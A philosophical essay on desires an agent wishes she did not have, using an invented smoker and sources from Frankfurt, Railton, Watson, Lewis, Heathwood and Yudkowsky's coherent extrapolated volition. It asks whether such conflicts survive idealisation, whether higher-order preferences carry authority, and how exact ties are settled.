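# Desires an Agent Wishes It Did Not Have: Weighing Them After Idealisation, and Breaking Exact Ties

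## Wanting something and wishing not to want it

A person can want something and also wish that she did not want it. Many smokers are in this position, as is anyone who still loves a person they have good reason to leave. Much of the philosophical writing on such conflicts concerns free will, but they also matter to theories of value on which what is good for someone depends on what she would want if she knew more and had thought longer. Defenders of these theories have to say what follows if the conflict would remain even then, including in the awkward case where its two sides weigh exactly the same.

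Nora, an invented smoker, wants to smoke because she likes the taste and because a cigarette gives her ten minutes away from her desk. She also wishes she did not want to. She knows the medical facts and what stopping would involve. After years of thinking about both, she still has the desire and the wish to be without it, and the two are equally strong.

Nora's case differs from the more common conflict between wanting to smoke and wanting to stay healthy. Someone can be torn between cigarettes and health without having any opinion about her own desires, whereas Nora disapproves of one of hers.

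### Levels of desire

The usual vocabulary goes back to Frankfurt's *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971), which defines a *first-order desire* as a desire to do or not to do something. *Second Order Desires (Frankfurt)*, a short note on the idea, defines it more broadly as a desire for something other than a desire. This is more useful here because people want outcomes as well as actions. Nora's desire to smoke is first-order under both definitions.

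A *meta-preference* is a preference about which desires to have or to act on. Frankfurt speaks of second-order desires, and other writers speak of second-order or higher-order preferences. A *meta-level dispreference* is a meta-preference against having one of one's own desires, or against being moved by it. Nora's wish is an example. Such a dispreference need not be a moral judgement, or even a wise one. Frankfurt notes that people can form such attitudes capriciously, and that these attitudes express evaluations only in the sense that they are preferences.

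Frankfurt's best-known example is the unwilling addict, a man who hates his addiction and tries everything he can think of to beat it, but takes the drug every time. He has conflicting first-order desires, to take the drug and to refrain, and he also wants the desire to refrain to be the one that moves him. Frankfurt compares him with a second addict, whom he calls a wanton. The wanton has the same physical condition and may feel the same conflicting desires, but has no preference about which one prevails. He can be frustrated, since one desire goes unmet whichever wins, but he cannot lose the conflict as the unwilling addict does, because he has no side in it. Frankfurt also claims that the unwilling addict makes the desire to refrain "more truly his own". This claim is about the authority of the higher-order desire, and it needs a separate argument.

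A dispreference about a desire can be against having it or against being moved to act by it, and the difference affects what would satisfy the dispreference. Frankfurt describes a physician who treats drug addicts and thinks he would help them better if he knew what their craving was like. The physician wants to have a desire for the drug but does not want to take it, and he might sensibly arrange things so that he could not take it even if the craving came. So a person can want to have a desire without wanting to act on it. Frankfurt reserves the term *second-order volition* for wanting a certain desire to be the one that moves one to act.

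The same distinction applies to dispreferences. If Nora minds having the craving, leaving the cigarettes in the drawer doesn't satisfy her wish, because she could go a year without smoking and still crave a cigarette every morning. She could even say, without contradicting herself, that she would rather not want cigarettes but that, as long as she does, she would rather smoke than sit there wanting to. If she instead minds being moved by the craving, she gets what she wished for each time she declines a cigarette, even if she still craves it.

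| What happens | Her desire to smoke | Dispreference against having the desire | Dispreference against being moved by it |
|---|---|---|---|
| She wants to smoke and does | satisfied | frustrated | frustrated |
| She wants to smoke and refrains | frustrated | frustrated | satisfied |
| She loses the desire and does not smoke | no longer there | satisfied | satisfied |

Like most people who wish a desire away, Nora also minds giving in to it, which is why a choice about a single cigarette divides her. If she minded only having the desire, her wish would count equally against the first two rows, and nothing would oppose her desire to smoke in the choice between them. The last row raises a different difficulty, because it is not obvious whether a desire that has gone leaves behind anything that should still count.

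### Why ask what she would want

People often want things because they have made a mistake, which is a problem for the simpler approach of going by what they want now. *On the limits of idealized values* describes Alfred, who wants his new puppy to be happy. The puppy is actually a non-conscious robot planted by aliens, and Alfred would stop caring about it in this way if he knew. So even by his own standards, his wanting it to be happy does not settle whether its happiness matters.

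Railton (1986), in *Moral Realism*, built a theory of a person's good on this thought. His example is Lonnie, who feels ill in a foreign country and craves a glass of milk. Lonnie is dehydrated but cannot tell this from how he feels. Milk would make him worse, whereas clear fluids would soon help. Lonnie-Plus is Lonnie with complete and vivid knowledge of himself and his surroundings, unlimited imagination, and no faults in his reasoning from ends to means. Lonnie-Plus would want Lonnie to want water.

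For any person A, there is an idealised version, A+. On this account, something is good for A if it would satisfy what Railton calls an objective interest of A's. To find those interests, we ask what A+ would want A to want, or more generally to seek, if A+ were about to find herself in A's actual condition and circumstances. We ask what A+ would want for A, rather than for herself, because their needs may be quite different. For instance, A+ has no use for more information because she already has all of it, but she might well want A to find some out. Philosophers call these *ideal-adviser theories* because A+ serves as a perfectly informed adviser to A. Recent critics include Zhuang (2025), who argues in *An Objection to Railton's Full-Information Analysis of Non-Moral Value* that such an analysis can hardly achieve all its goals.

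The adviser supplies a want about wants, so Nora's conflict is close to the centre of the theory. Railton considers someone who desires a thing, wonders whether it is really part of her good, and then learns that with full information she would want herself not to want it. He thinks this would strengthen her doubt but grants that it might not remove the desire, "desires being what they are". If she were vividly convinced of it, she would presumably feel that it counted against acting on the desire. This is weaker than a verdict against acting, so it allows for Nora's case, in which the desire to smoke remains as strong as ever.

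The other main source for the idea of an idealised agent is work on artificial intelligence. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) asked what a very powerful AI should do if its builders could get it to do anything they chose. He starts with an example in which Fred wants a diamond that is in one of two boxes, A and B. Fred guesses that it is in box A and asks for that box, but the diamond is in box B. Fred's *decision* is for box A, but in a clear sense he wants box B, and Yudkowsky calls this his *volition*. Yudkowsky argues that giving Fred box A would not really help him. Fred would be disappointed when he opened it and would wish he had chosen box B. He wanted the diamond all along, and would have asked for box B if he had known the diamond was there.

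Fred only needs to learn one fact, but other cases need much more. The proposal, coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), is that the AI should act on the wishes humanity would have with more knowledge and quicker thinking, if we were also "more the people we wished we were" and had grown up further together, where those wishes agree. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later outline, adds that nobody should try this with the first advanced AI they build.

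Meta-preferences enter the proposal in at least two places. Yudkowsky observes that "we may want things we don't want to want", and the clause about the people we wished we were is partly meant to deal with this. He also wants the procedure to check whether Fred would want a given desire included in his volition before working out what that volition favours. Nora could fail to give a clear answer at either point. Yudkowsky calls this sort of self-contradiction in a person's extrapolated wishes *muddle*, as with someone who would not want a banana if he got one and would complain indignantly if he did not. He distinguishes it from *spread*, where an extrapolation could come out in several different ways. Nora's case would be spread if it were uncertain whether she would still want to smoke when better informed, but it is muddle if she certainly would and would certainly wish she did not.

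The term *extrapolated agent* is useful for both kinds of theory. It refers to the hypothetical version of a person who knows the facts, has weighed the arguments and knows herself. A similar list on Arbital also includes "to some degree, greater self-control", with the caveat that this raises the question of which parts of the self should control which others. That question matters a lot in Nora's case. If the extrapolated Nora has perfect self-control, and self-control means that her view of her desires governs what she does, then her wish wins because of how the extrapolation was defined. It is better to leave self-control out of the definition so that the conflict stays visible.

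### The question, and a second one beside it

Someone like Nora therefore faces three questions. The first is whether the conflict survives extrapolation or rests on a mistake that the extrapolated agent would no longer make. If it survives, the second is how to weigh a desire for cigarettes against a wish about that desire, given that they are attitudes to different things. If the two come out exactly equal, so that smoking and refraining are equally good by her own standards, the third is what settles the matter. Railton foresaw something like this last case. In a footnote he allows that A+ might find several sets of wants equally appealing, and concludes that the notion of a person's good would then be "just pluralistic". That may be a good account of her good, but it does not help Nora decide whether to smoke.

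What someone else ought to do for her may differ from what she most wants, as Fred's case shows. Even once it is clear that Fred wants the diamond, Yudkowsky can think of half a dozen ways to respond. He could advise Fred to ask for box B, open both boxes and let him look, or hand B over. He could also destroy box A with a flamethrower, quietly move the diamond into it, or let Fred get it wrong so that he takes more care next time. Knowing that Fred wants the diamond is not enough to decide among these.

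A helper may have reason to stop short of what the other person would want on reflection. Yudkowsky thinks that in everyday life nobody should extrapolate a friend's wishes past the point where the friend would readily agree, because people are bad at it and too fond of running other people's lives for their own good. If the friend has heard the argument and still disagrees, he thinks the helper should accept that. He does not extend this rule to a genie that grants dangerous wishes after a warning. A helper may also refuse on ethical grounds. In one of Yudkowsky's examples, Fred has a deeply repressed desire to murder a man called Steve, though he consciously believes that murder is wrong. Yudkowsky asks whether killing Steve would count as helping Fred, and adds that he would not do it whatever the answer, since he need not help people in ways that conflict with his own ethics. Elsewhere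 he says he would refuse to help with some things even if people wanted them coherently.

Suppose Nora asks a friend who is going to the shop to bring back a packet. He might buy it because she asked, refuse because he dislikes buying tobacco, or toss a coin. Any of these would settle whether he buys the packet, but none would make it true that Nora, all things considered, wants to smoke or wants not to. Arbital describes a case with the same structure, in which two people ask for juice, the helper can bring only one kind, and no kind suits both. It suggests finding a juice that one of them likes and the other does not much mind, and flipping a coin or doing something similar to decide who gets their way. The coin flip settles which juice the helper brings without changing what either person likes.

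## Which conflicts disappear when the agent is better informed

Loeb opens *Full-Information Theories of Individual Good* (1995) with three desires of his own that one more fact would weaken or remove. He is thirsty, but would not want to drink from a certain glass if he learned that it held poison. He wants to see a man hanged, but would stop wanting it if he learned that the man is the defence attorney. His wish to give up philosophy and become a lifeguard would fade if he heard that lifeguards earn even less. In each case, the information seems to improve his attitude.

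Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, explains why such changes count as improvements. Someone with a false picture of an option in a sense desires the option as she wrongly imagines it. If she would lose the desire on seeing what the option is really like, it makes sense to say that she never really wanted that option. She needs to know what an option would be like to live through, as well as facts about it. Sobel quotes the nineteenth-century philosopher Henry Sidgwick, who wrote of "a perfect forecast, emotional as well as intellectual".

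Either side of a conflict like Nora's could fail this test. Suppose an earlier Nora, who had thought less about it, believed that cigarettes calmed her down, when what calmed her was spending ten minutes away from her desk. Once she knew this, she might want the break and not care about the cigarette. Or suppose she wished the craving away because she thought it made her short-tempered with her colleagues, and they told her it didn't. She might then lose the wish but still have the craving. In both cases only one side of the conflict remains, so there is nothing to weigh.

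Arguments work less directly, since they often show that two attitudes don't fit together without showing which one to give up. If Nora disapproves of her craving because she thinks nobody should depend on a substance, a friend might point out that she depends on coffee. She could then give up the principle or start disapproving of her coffee habit too. Self-knowledge can show her where an attitude came from, which sometimes undermines it. More self-control changes which attitude governs her behaviour, but gives her no reason to drop either. If that control extends to rewriting her own desires, she can use it to remove either attitude.

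### Losing the desire and losing the wish

In Yudkowsky's longer version of the Fred and Steve example, extrapolation removes a first-order desire. Fred has decided to murder Steve, and says this is because Steve hurts other people. An examination of his mind shows that he wants to kill Steve because he hates him, and that the rest is rationalisation. Fred also believes that hatred is never a good reason to kill, and he hopes one day to become a celestial being of pure energy who hates nobody. He will eventually realise that there are no such beings, but his wish to be free of hatred would survive this discovery and grow stronger over the years. If his hatred faded, he would repudiate the desire to kill Steve and be horrified at his earlier self.

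Yudkowsky concludes that Fred's volition does not include killing Steve. He calls this a *medium-distance* extrapolation because Fred would need a lot of education and argument before the conclusion became obvious in retrospect. Fred would readily accept a short-distance extrapolation if someone explained it, and would find a long-distance one incomprehensible.

Better information accounts for only part of this. Self-knowledge would tell Fred that he hates Steve, and that alone might shake him, given what he believes about hatred. But the extrapolation also involves reducing his hatred and seeing what he would want then, and reducing his hatred doesn't teach him anything. A procedure that reduced his scruples instead might well produce a Fred who was embarrassed that he had ever hesitated. The reason to favour the first change is that Fred hopes to stop hating people. So the result that seemed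 to come from better information depends partly on one of his meta-preferences. Yudkowsky suspects that if people routinely modified themselves, we would treat Fred's predictable regret after such a change much like his regret at choosing the wrong box. That is plausible for Fred, whose hope is getting stronger, but it helps less with Nora, whose wish is not getting stronger relative to her craving.

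Better information can also remove the meta-preference. Larry is a closeted gay man who grew up believing that homosexuality is disgusting and wrong. When he notices that he wants to sleep with his friend Ted, the desire repels him and he wishes desperately to be rid of it. His shame is open to correction because it depends on a belief, not because it came from other people. Larry wants to do the right thing but is mistaken about what that is. If he came to see that there was nothing wrong with wanting Ted, he would have no reason to wish the desire away.

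A theory that derives moral values from the extrapolation cannot list "homosexuality is not wrong" among the facts that the extrapolated Larry knows, because the extrapolation is supposed to produce such answers. It can correct his belief that a god would be offended, or that he would be harming Ted. It can also make him notice that he accepts other harmless pleasures. That would probably resolve the conflict for most people in Larry's position, but his disgust might remain as a habit after every belief behind it had gone. He might also have a different, well-informed reason to wish he were attracted to women, for instance if he lived among very few gay men and could not afford to move.

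The same difficulty arose in a dispute about religious belief in the comments on *Vladimir Putin’s CEV is probably not that bad*, which Habryka posted in April 2026 on LessWrong, a forum that has hosted much of the discussion of CEV. Some zealots want sinners to burn in hell because they think God wants it, and this preference should disappear if they learn that there is no God. One commenter replied that by then hell may simply be part of a zealot's picture of a just world, so he would still want it. Habryka guessed that very few people with intact minds would end up preferring to believe important falsehoods. That reply addresses only a zealot who needs the false belief to sustain his preference, while the commenter meant one who would keep the preference without it.

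An attitude that began as a means to something else can therefore become one that the agent holds for its own sake. One way to test whether Nora's has is to imagine a cigarette with no effect on her health, her budget or anything else she cares about. If she would no longer mind wanting one, her wish not to want cigarettes was really about those other things, and her conflict is the ordinary one between smoking and health.

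### What the procedure already assumes

Fred's case suggests that the idealisation procedure relies on meta-preferences as well as testing them. Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022) make this point about idealised preferences in general in *Recognising the importance of preference change*. They observe that the usual conditions of full information, rational reflection, enough time and no pressure "are themselves meta-preferences". Someone could reasonably feel that her true preferences show in the more emotional parts of her life. Franklin and colleagues cite research in which emotional decisions were sometimes more consistent than unemotional ones.

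The conditions chosen for the extrapolation can bias the result. Suppose Nora's wish tends to be stronger on quiet Sundays and her desire stronger after a bad meeting, though the two are equal over the week as a whole. An extrapolation that gives her plenty of time and no pressure in effect recreates her Sundays, so it tends to favour the wish.

Yudkowsky's rule that a person's volition should include only the desires she wants it to include shows the problem more openly. If Nora does not want her desire to smoke included, it is dropped before anyone has compared it with her wish not to have it, and the conflict ends without her having learned anything. But she can wish she didn't want to smoke and still think the desire should count for as long as she has it, just as someone embarrassed by his taste in music may still want a say in what is played. Franklin and colleagues add that a weak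 meta-preference should not automatically override a strong first-order preference. Yudkowsky's rule, taken literally, would let it.

The philosopher David Enoch goes further and doubts that theories of this kind have any good reason to idealise. Sobel reports Enoch's argument, which compares desires to the readings on a watch. People change a watch's batteries because the time doesn't depend on what the watch shows. If the watch's reading determined the time, a flat battery would not be a defect. Similarly, if a person's desires determine what is good for her, it is hard to see what her improved desires would be more accurate about.

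Sobel argues that better-informed desires are more accurate about the options. He compares the idealisation to a careful test of which ice cream someone likes best. The testers might clean the taster's palate between flavours, make sure she was equally hungry for each, and vary the order. They could do all this without knowing which flavour ought to win, so they would not be rigging the test.

This is a good defence of giving the agent facts and a vivid sense of what her options are like, but a much weaker defence of making her calm, patient or more like the person she wishes she were. If those last three conditions belong in the procedure, it is probably because the agent wants them there. Relying on what she wants may be harmless when her meta-preferences are not in dispute, but in Nora's case a meta-preference is one side of the conflict.

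### Learning first or changing first

Varying the order of the flavours works because someone who has tried the vanilla is still much the same person when she tries the pistachio, whereas an agent may change substantially during extrapolation. Habryka's post argued that even a brutal ruler would probably want a world of flourishing people if he no longer had to cling to power, could learn any fact he liked and could make himself wiser. A reply on the forum the following month objected that what he ended up wanting might depend on whether he learned things or changed himself first.

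The example in the reply was Hitler. If he first gained a perfect knowledge of economics, sociology and psychology, he might discover that the things he blamed on Jews had other causes, and give up his antisemitism. But if he first gained complete control over his own mind, he might notice that learning can change a person's values, and make his ideals immune to anything he learned later. The reply's proposal was to put knowledge first, with the caveat that this isn't a clean solution. Someone who knows everything but reasons badly will interpret what he knows to suit himself, and improving his reasoning already changes him.

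One participant doubted that anybody would take the second path. If a hatred is only a means to some other end, making it permanent creates a competing end. This is a fair point about a person who knows that his hatred is a means, but Larry doesn't know that his shame rests on a mistake. If he could rewrite his desires before he found out, he would erase his attraction to men, and the shame would go too because he would have nothing left to be ashamed of. Learning the truth afterwards would not bring the attraction back.

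Another participant answered that order-dependence is only a form of what Yudkowsky calls spread. In his example, someone has a 30 per cent chance of wanting a banana tomorrow, depending on something random, unknown or too hard to compute. The procedure would therefore consider every order of learning and self-change and look for what the resulting agents have in common. The participant admitted that this leaves open how much weight to give those agents when they disagree. Unlike in the banana example, whoever designs the procedure can also choose the order, and could do so to favour one side.

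The weighting would matter for someone like Nora. Suppose that half the orders in which she could learn things lead her to smoke without a qualm, and the other half lead her to lose the craving. She would have no inner conflict in either case, but the procedure as a whole might still give no answer. That would be a tie between different people she could become, whereas in the conflict described at the start, a single Nora has both attitudes and keeps them whatever order she learns things in.

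### Ending a conflict by dropping one side

An agent can end up without a conflict and still not have resolved it. Armstrong's *An overall schema for the friendly AI problems* (2015) describes someone who keeps revising her values to remove inconsistencies, and stops when they are consistent and she has no further urge to change them. This stopping rule does not refer to the values she began with. Mistakes along the way also tend to end the process too early, because if she reaches a consistent position by accident, she will stay there.

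Armstrong gives the example of someone trying to reconcile the preservation of human cultures with individual freedom. Balancing the two values is complicated, and it becomes much easier if she drops one of them. The dropped value is then unlikely to come back. Nora could do the same with either side of her conflict. She would be equally stable as a contented smoker and as someone who never thinks about cigarettes, so her stability doesn't show that she dropped the right side, or that she should have dropped either.

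One reader suggested a rule against resolving inconsistencies in ways that simplify a person's morality, and Armstrong replied that he had proposed something close to it. Another reader pointed out that such a rule would protect some things not worth keeping. A man who applies one set of moral rules to people of his own race and another to everyone else has a more complex morality than someone who applies the same rules to everyone.

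It may be better to ask what the agent learned that removed each lost attitude. This question has a good answer for Larry's shame, but it would have none for a craving Nora deleted because life was tidier without it, or for a wish she gave up because she was tired of arguing with herself. Fred is harder to classify because he learned something about his motives, but the procedure also reduced his hatred.

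### Whether anyone could be fully informed

The discussion so far has assumed that a fully informed version of a person is possible. Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, argued that the whole approach is unworkable. For example, an adviser would have to experience all of her possible first kisses to know what each would be like, but after one she could no longer experience another as someone who had never kissed anybody. Wiping her memory each time would avoid this problem, but she would then judge each kiss without knowing the others, and somebody would still have to compare the verdicts.

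Connie Rosati, another philosopher, raised two further objections, which Norlin (1995) sets out in a review of her work. One is that the adviser may care about things that mean nothing to the person she advises. For example, a person might freely point out her friends' faults because she lacks the empathy to see how this makes them feel. Her adviser must understand how they feel, which requires empathy, and so may want her to be kinder. But it is unclear why this should matter to someone without empathy. Norlin compares her to a person who hates chocolate, who has no reason to order a chocolate pie just because an imaginary chocolate-loving version of herself wants her to.

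Rosati's other objection is that the adviser could not be one coherent person. A life of sympathetic attention to others and a life of resolute obtuseness would each give the chooser different sensibilities, so choosing between them is unlike choosing between ice creams. To appreciate both lives from the inside, an adviser would need to be so changeable that she had no personality of her own on which to base a preference.

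Norlin replies that Rosati shows only that such an adviser is very hard to imagine, not that she is impossible. He also suggests requiring the adviser to know only what the person herself is capable of knowing. The adviser can then stay recognisably the same person, and Rosati might accept such an account. Sobel notes that some well-known versions of the theory never required full information. Bernard Williams required only that the agent have no false beliefs, and David Lewis only that she be able to imagine her options accurately. In 2009, Sobel still considered informed-desire accounts the most plausible theories of well-being available, despite his earlier criticisms.

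In a related argument, Rosati held that full-information accounts identify a person with her current motivations, and so cannot deal properly with the question of what kind of person to be, since her ideals may conflict with those motivations. Beaulieu (1997) replies that a person's ideals are among her motivations. This seems right, and it applies to Nora. Her wish to be free of the craving is as much a part of her as the craving is, so the extrapolation has to start from both.

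Requiring less information of the agent removes most of the difficulty for the choice about a single cigarette, because Nora has smoked and refrained many times and knows what each is like. Losing the desire altogether is closer to Sobel's first kisses. Without the craving, Nora might not fully remember what she had liked about smoking, and while she still has it, she can only partly imagine not caring. She can ask people who have stopped, but they have already gone through the change she is trying to assess. Her information about that option may never be perfect, but it could be good enough for her to have a settled view.

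### The conflict that remains

The extrapolated Nora knows that she could take her ten minutes outside without a cigarette. Sometimes she does, and she still wants one because she likes the taste. She would mind wanting cigarettes even if they were harmless, since she dislikes planning her day around a craving. She knows roughly how she came to have both the desire and her objection to it, and this knowledge has weakened neither. Both remain whether she starts with the medical facts or with her own motives, and she has not altered herself to remove the conflict.

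Further facts are unlikely to help a smoker who wishes she didn't want to smoke if she already has an accurate idea of what smoking and stopping would be like, and her attitudes are responses to it. She can want a cigarette and wish she didn't want it without contradicting herself or making any other mistake, unlike someone who believes two incompatible things. Her difficulty is that when someone offers her a cigarette, she can act on only one of these attitudes.

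## Whether the higher-level preference has authority

If Nora's wish always took precedence over her desire, even the faintest wish would override the strongest craving, and nobody would need to compare their strengths. Attitudes at the same level could still tie. She might want tea exactly as much as coffee, or wish to be free of cravings exactly as much as she wished to be more relaxed about her vices. But a desire could never tie with a wish about that desire, so her case would pose no special problem. We therefore need to know whether the wish has this authority before weighing the two.

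A wish could also have a weaker authority than this, getting somewhat more weight than its strength alone would give it, because it is about a desire, but not always winning. The wish and the craving could still tie, but only when the craving was stronger. How much extra weight the wish should get is a separate problem.

### Identification and valuing

Frankfurt's argument starts from the unwilling addict, who identifies himself with his desire to refrain and withdraws from his desire for the drug. Frankfurt thinks the addict can then sensibly say that a force other than his own moves him to take the drug. If so, it would be odd to include the craving when we work out what he wants, since the craving is more like something that happens to him.

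Unlike the strength of his desires, this explains why the addict seems not to get what he most wants when he takes the drug. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009), philosophers typically measure a desire's strength by its power over action, so the stronger of two desires is the one the agent is disposed to act on, other things being equal. By that measure, the addict gets what he most wants every time he takes the drug, which is hard to believe when he has tried everything he can think of to stop.

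Still, Frankfurt is asking which desires are a person's own, and someone might benefit from satisfying a desire she regards as an intrusion. A woman who falls in love against her better judgement may resent the feeling yet be much happier when the other person loves her back.

In *Dispositional theories of value*, first published in 1989, Lewis (1999) holds that something is a value exactly when we would be inclined to value it in ideal conditions, and that to value something is to desire to desire it. Newman, De Freitas and Knobe (2014), in *Beliefs About the True Self Explain Asymmetries Based on Moral Judgment*, illustrate the idea with a frustrated parent who wants to treat her child fairly but sometimes also wants to scream. On Lewis's account, she values fairness but not screaming because she wants to want to be fair and has no desire to want to scream.

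Because Lewis's definition refers to ideal conditions, it fits well with theories that ask what an extrapolated agent would want. If the extrapolated Nora has no desire to desire cigarettes, then she doesn't value smoking, however much she wants to smoke. But it doesn't follow that her desire counts for nothing. The definition is only an account of what valuing is, and someone could accept it while holding that a person's good depends partly on things she merely desires.

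Another question is what kind of second-order desire Nora has. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that Lewis needs second-order desires held for their own sake, whereas most seem to be instrumental. In its example, a man wants to yell at a drunk outside his window, but wants not to act on this desire because he doesn't want rocks thrown at the glass. He might also want to be a tolerant person, in which case keeping quiet would be an instance of tolerance rather than a means to it.

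Nora's wish may be like that. She dislikes planning her day around a craving, so perhaps she wants to be in charge of her day for its own sake, and losing the craving would be one way to achieve that. Her underlying concern would then be a first-order desire about how she lives, and it would be unclear why the wish should have any special authority of its own.

### Watson's objection

Watson (1975), in *Free Agency*, agrees with Frankfurt that people can fail to do what they most want even when they act intentionally. He thinks "what one most wants" can mean either the object of one's strongest desire or what one most values, where valuing something means thinking it good or worthwhile. A mother might have a sudden urge to drown her screaming child in the bath. In Watson's view, she gives drowning the child no value at all, rather than a small positive value that other considerations outweigh.

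He objects that Frankfurt's second-order volitions are simply more desires, so adding them to a conflict increases the number of competitors without giving any of them a special position. This fits his distinction between valuing and desiring, which depends on why someone wants a thing and what role the want plays among her other ends, not on what the want is about. So a want doesn't become a value just because it is about another desire.

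The objection may lead to a regress. Suppose Nora's wish outranks her craving because she sides with the wish. We can then ask what gives her siding its authority. If the answer is that she also wants to have the wish, the same question arises about that third-order desire, and so on. Stopping at the second level looks arbitrary, because she might have no view about which of her second-order wishes should prevail, and so be a wanton with respect to those wishes.

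Frankfurt had partly anticipated this in 1971, when he wrote that a decisive commitment to a desire leaves no questions about higher orders. His later essay *Identification and Wholeheartedness* (1987) explains why such a commitment need not be arbitrary. Someone adding up a column of figures could go on checking it forever, but she can reasonably stop once she is confident that further checks would give the same answer. Similarly, a person can reasonably stop at a wish she holds wholeheartedly, with no reservations and no expectation that more thought would change her mind.

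I find this a good answer to the regress, but it bases authority on wholeheartedness rather than on the higher level. A father can love his children wholeheartedly without having formed any desire about that love. The answer also doesn't settle Nora's case. The strength of her craving does not show that her wish is half-hearted, since an addict can be wholly opposed to a craving he gives in to every day. But if she thinks her desire to smoke should still count for as long as she has it, she has a reservation about letting her wish settle the matter.

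### Preferences and considered judgements

A preference about one's desires is different from a considered judgement about them. Nora might wish she didn't want cigarettes, then reflect on the whole situation and decide that she ought to get rid of the wish, because it spoils every cigarette and has done nothing to reduce the craving. Her considered judgement would then favour the first-order desire over the meta-preference. If her considered judgement has authority, that authority can support either one.

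Watson gives two examples of what such a judgement might contain. One man believes his sexual inclinations are the work of the devil and sees no value in acting on them. Another man decides that celibacy would be the most fulfilling life for him but, unlike the first, thinks that sex has some value and that abstaining is a loss.

Nora resembles the second man. She thinks the taste of a cigarette is worth having, and that she loses something when she declines one. It doesn't matter that she would see no point in smoking if she had never developed the craving. Watson similarly says that people value eating partly because they get hungry. He contrasts valuing an activity in this way with wanting only to be rid of the discomfort of an unsatisfied desire. A tranquilliser or a cold shower would relieve that discomfort equally well, and a nicotine patch might do so for a smoker.

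On Watson's view, then, Nora's conflict could be between two things she values. But he explains valuing in terms of judging something good, while the theories that started this discussion explain what is good for Nora in terms of what she would want after extrapolation. If her wants get their authority from her judgements about what is good, we need to know what those judgements are about, and "what she would want" would be a circular answer. Lewis avoids the circle by building value out of desires alone, but that exposes him to Watson's objection. A defender of authority therefore has to explain either why one kind of desire is special or how a judgement of goodness can come before the facts about what Nora would want.

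### Counting desires at both levels

Another option is to give neither level authority. Heathwood (2019), in *Which Desires Are Relevant to Well-Being?*, defends a theory on which a person's well-being depends on how far her desires are satisfied, counting first-order and second-order desires alike. He counts actual desires instead of idealised ones, so he would not ask what an extrapolated Nora wants. But someone who does ask this could adopt his view about levels and count all the desires that survive extrapolation.

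Heathwood does impose one restriction. He holds that a desire affects well-being only if the person is genuinely attracted to its object, and not merely disposed to pursue it. This lets him explain a case that seems to support the authority of the higher-level preference. Derek Parfit imagined giving someone an addictive drug that produces a strong desire for another injection every morning. The injections are neither pleasant nor painful, and the supply never runs out. A simple theory that adds up satisfied desires implies that the addict benefits every day, which seems wrong.

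One possible reason to discount the addict's desire is that he would rather not have it. Parfit suggested relying on global preferences, which are about a part of one's life considered as a whole, or about all of it. Heathwood's explanation is that the addict is disposed to take the drug but doesn't find it appealing. This explanation doesn't depend on higher-level preferences, and Nora's desire would still count under it because she likes the taste.

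The restriction can even work against self-restraint. Heathwood describes a smoker who resolves to quit and spends a month resisting almost constant cravings. In one version, the man then dies of an unrelated brain aneurysm before he gets any of the health benefits. He did what he most wanted throughout the month, yet he seems to have been worse off for it. Heathwood proposes to handle this by excluding the desire to quit, since the man was not attracted in the relevant way to going without cigarettes.

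Whether Nora's wish counts would therefore depend on how she holds it. If it is only a cool resolution, only her craving counts. If the thought of a morning without cravings appeals to her in its own right, both attitudes count. This seems to me to undervalue cool resolutions, which people often care about a great deal. But it is at least a principled way to treat a wish about a desire like any other want.

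### A passing whim and a runaway slave

Suppose Nora has also loved singing in a choir for twenty years. One day she reads about a man who owns almost nothing and has no hobbies, and for a few minutes she faintly wishes she cared less about singing. If meta-preferences always take priority, skipping rehearsals is the better choice by her own standards, at least during those few minutes. This can't be right, and extrapolation need not remove the whim, because a well-informed person can have whims too.

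In defence of authority, Frankfurt can reply that the agent hasn't committed herself to the wish, and someone who prefers considered judgements can reply that she never judged singing to be a waste of time. Lewis could perhaps say that a faint desire to desire something is only a faint valuing. But if strength matters at the higher level, we need a reason why it should stop mattering when a higher-level desire is weighed against a first-order one. All these replies give up the claim that a meta-preference wins just because it is a meta-preference.

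Heathwood's approach handles the choir case easily, because a deep love of singing outweighs a few minutes of mild attraction to a simpler life. It has more trouble when a person wholeheartedly rejects a desire, such as an addict's craving, that is stronger than her rejection of it. The approach then gives the craving more weight, and someone who has spent years trying to change may feel that the theory favours her addiction.

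Huckleberry Finn raises a different problem for the authority of the higher-level preference. In Mark Twain's novel, Huck helps Jim escape from slavery, although everyone around him has taught him that this is stealing. He decides to turn Jim in but can't do it when the chance comes, and he thinks worse of himself afterwards. His sympathy for Jim seems far better than the principle by which he condemns it. Nomy Arpaly and Timothy Schroeder argue that Huck deserves praise. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Arpaly holds that an act deserves praise only if it comes from a desire for what is in fact good, and that a sense of duty can be too mistaken to deserve any.

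This is a strong objection to giving authority to what a person now thinks of her desires, but a weaker one to giving it to an extrapolated agent's view. Huck's principle depends on false beliefs about Jim and about what counts as stealing, so it would probably disappear along with them, like Larry's shame. To apply the objection to an extrapolated agent, we would need a Huck who understood everything and still wished he didn't care about Jim. Most of us would still prefer his sympathy, but we would be judging by our own moral standards. Our preference would not show that his sympathy counted for more by his standards, which is what matters for a theory of his good.

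### Experiments on the true self

People's reactions to such cases may depend heavily on what they think of the desire. Knobe (2024), in *Second-Order Desires Are Not What Matters*, imagines Sandra, who craves heroin and wishes she didn't. Many people feel that the craving is not part of her true self. In the reverse case, Sandra has a strong aversion to heroin and wishes she could lose it, because her friends all use the drug and she wants to fit in. She rejects her aversion just as she rejected her craving, but people tend to think the aversion is part of her true self.

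Knobe's explanation is that people see the true self as whatever draws a person towards the good. His post gives no figures for Sandra, but he and his colleagues had earlier run experiments with the same structure. In one, Newman and colleagues gave 54 undergraduates a story about a man called Jim (not Twain's Jim). Half read that Jim believes in racial equality but sometimes feels a pull towards discrimination. The other half read that he believes in favouring his own race but sometimes feels a pull towards equality. In both versions he sometimes acts on the pull and wishes he could stop feeling it.

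The students rated several statements about Jim on a scale from 1 (strongly agree) to 9 (strongly disagree), so lower numbers mean more agreement.

| Statement about Jim | Average when the pull is towards equality | Average when the pull is towards discrimination |
|---|---|---|
| He values what he feels pulled towards | 4.41 | 6.63 |
| His true self draws him towards it | 4.07 | 5.63 |
| His feelings draw him towards it | 3.93 | 4.22 |
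| His beliefs draw him towards it | 6.33 | 6.59 |

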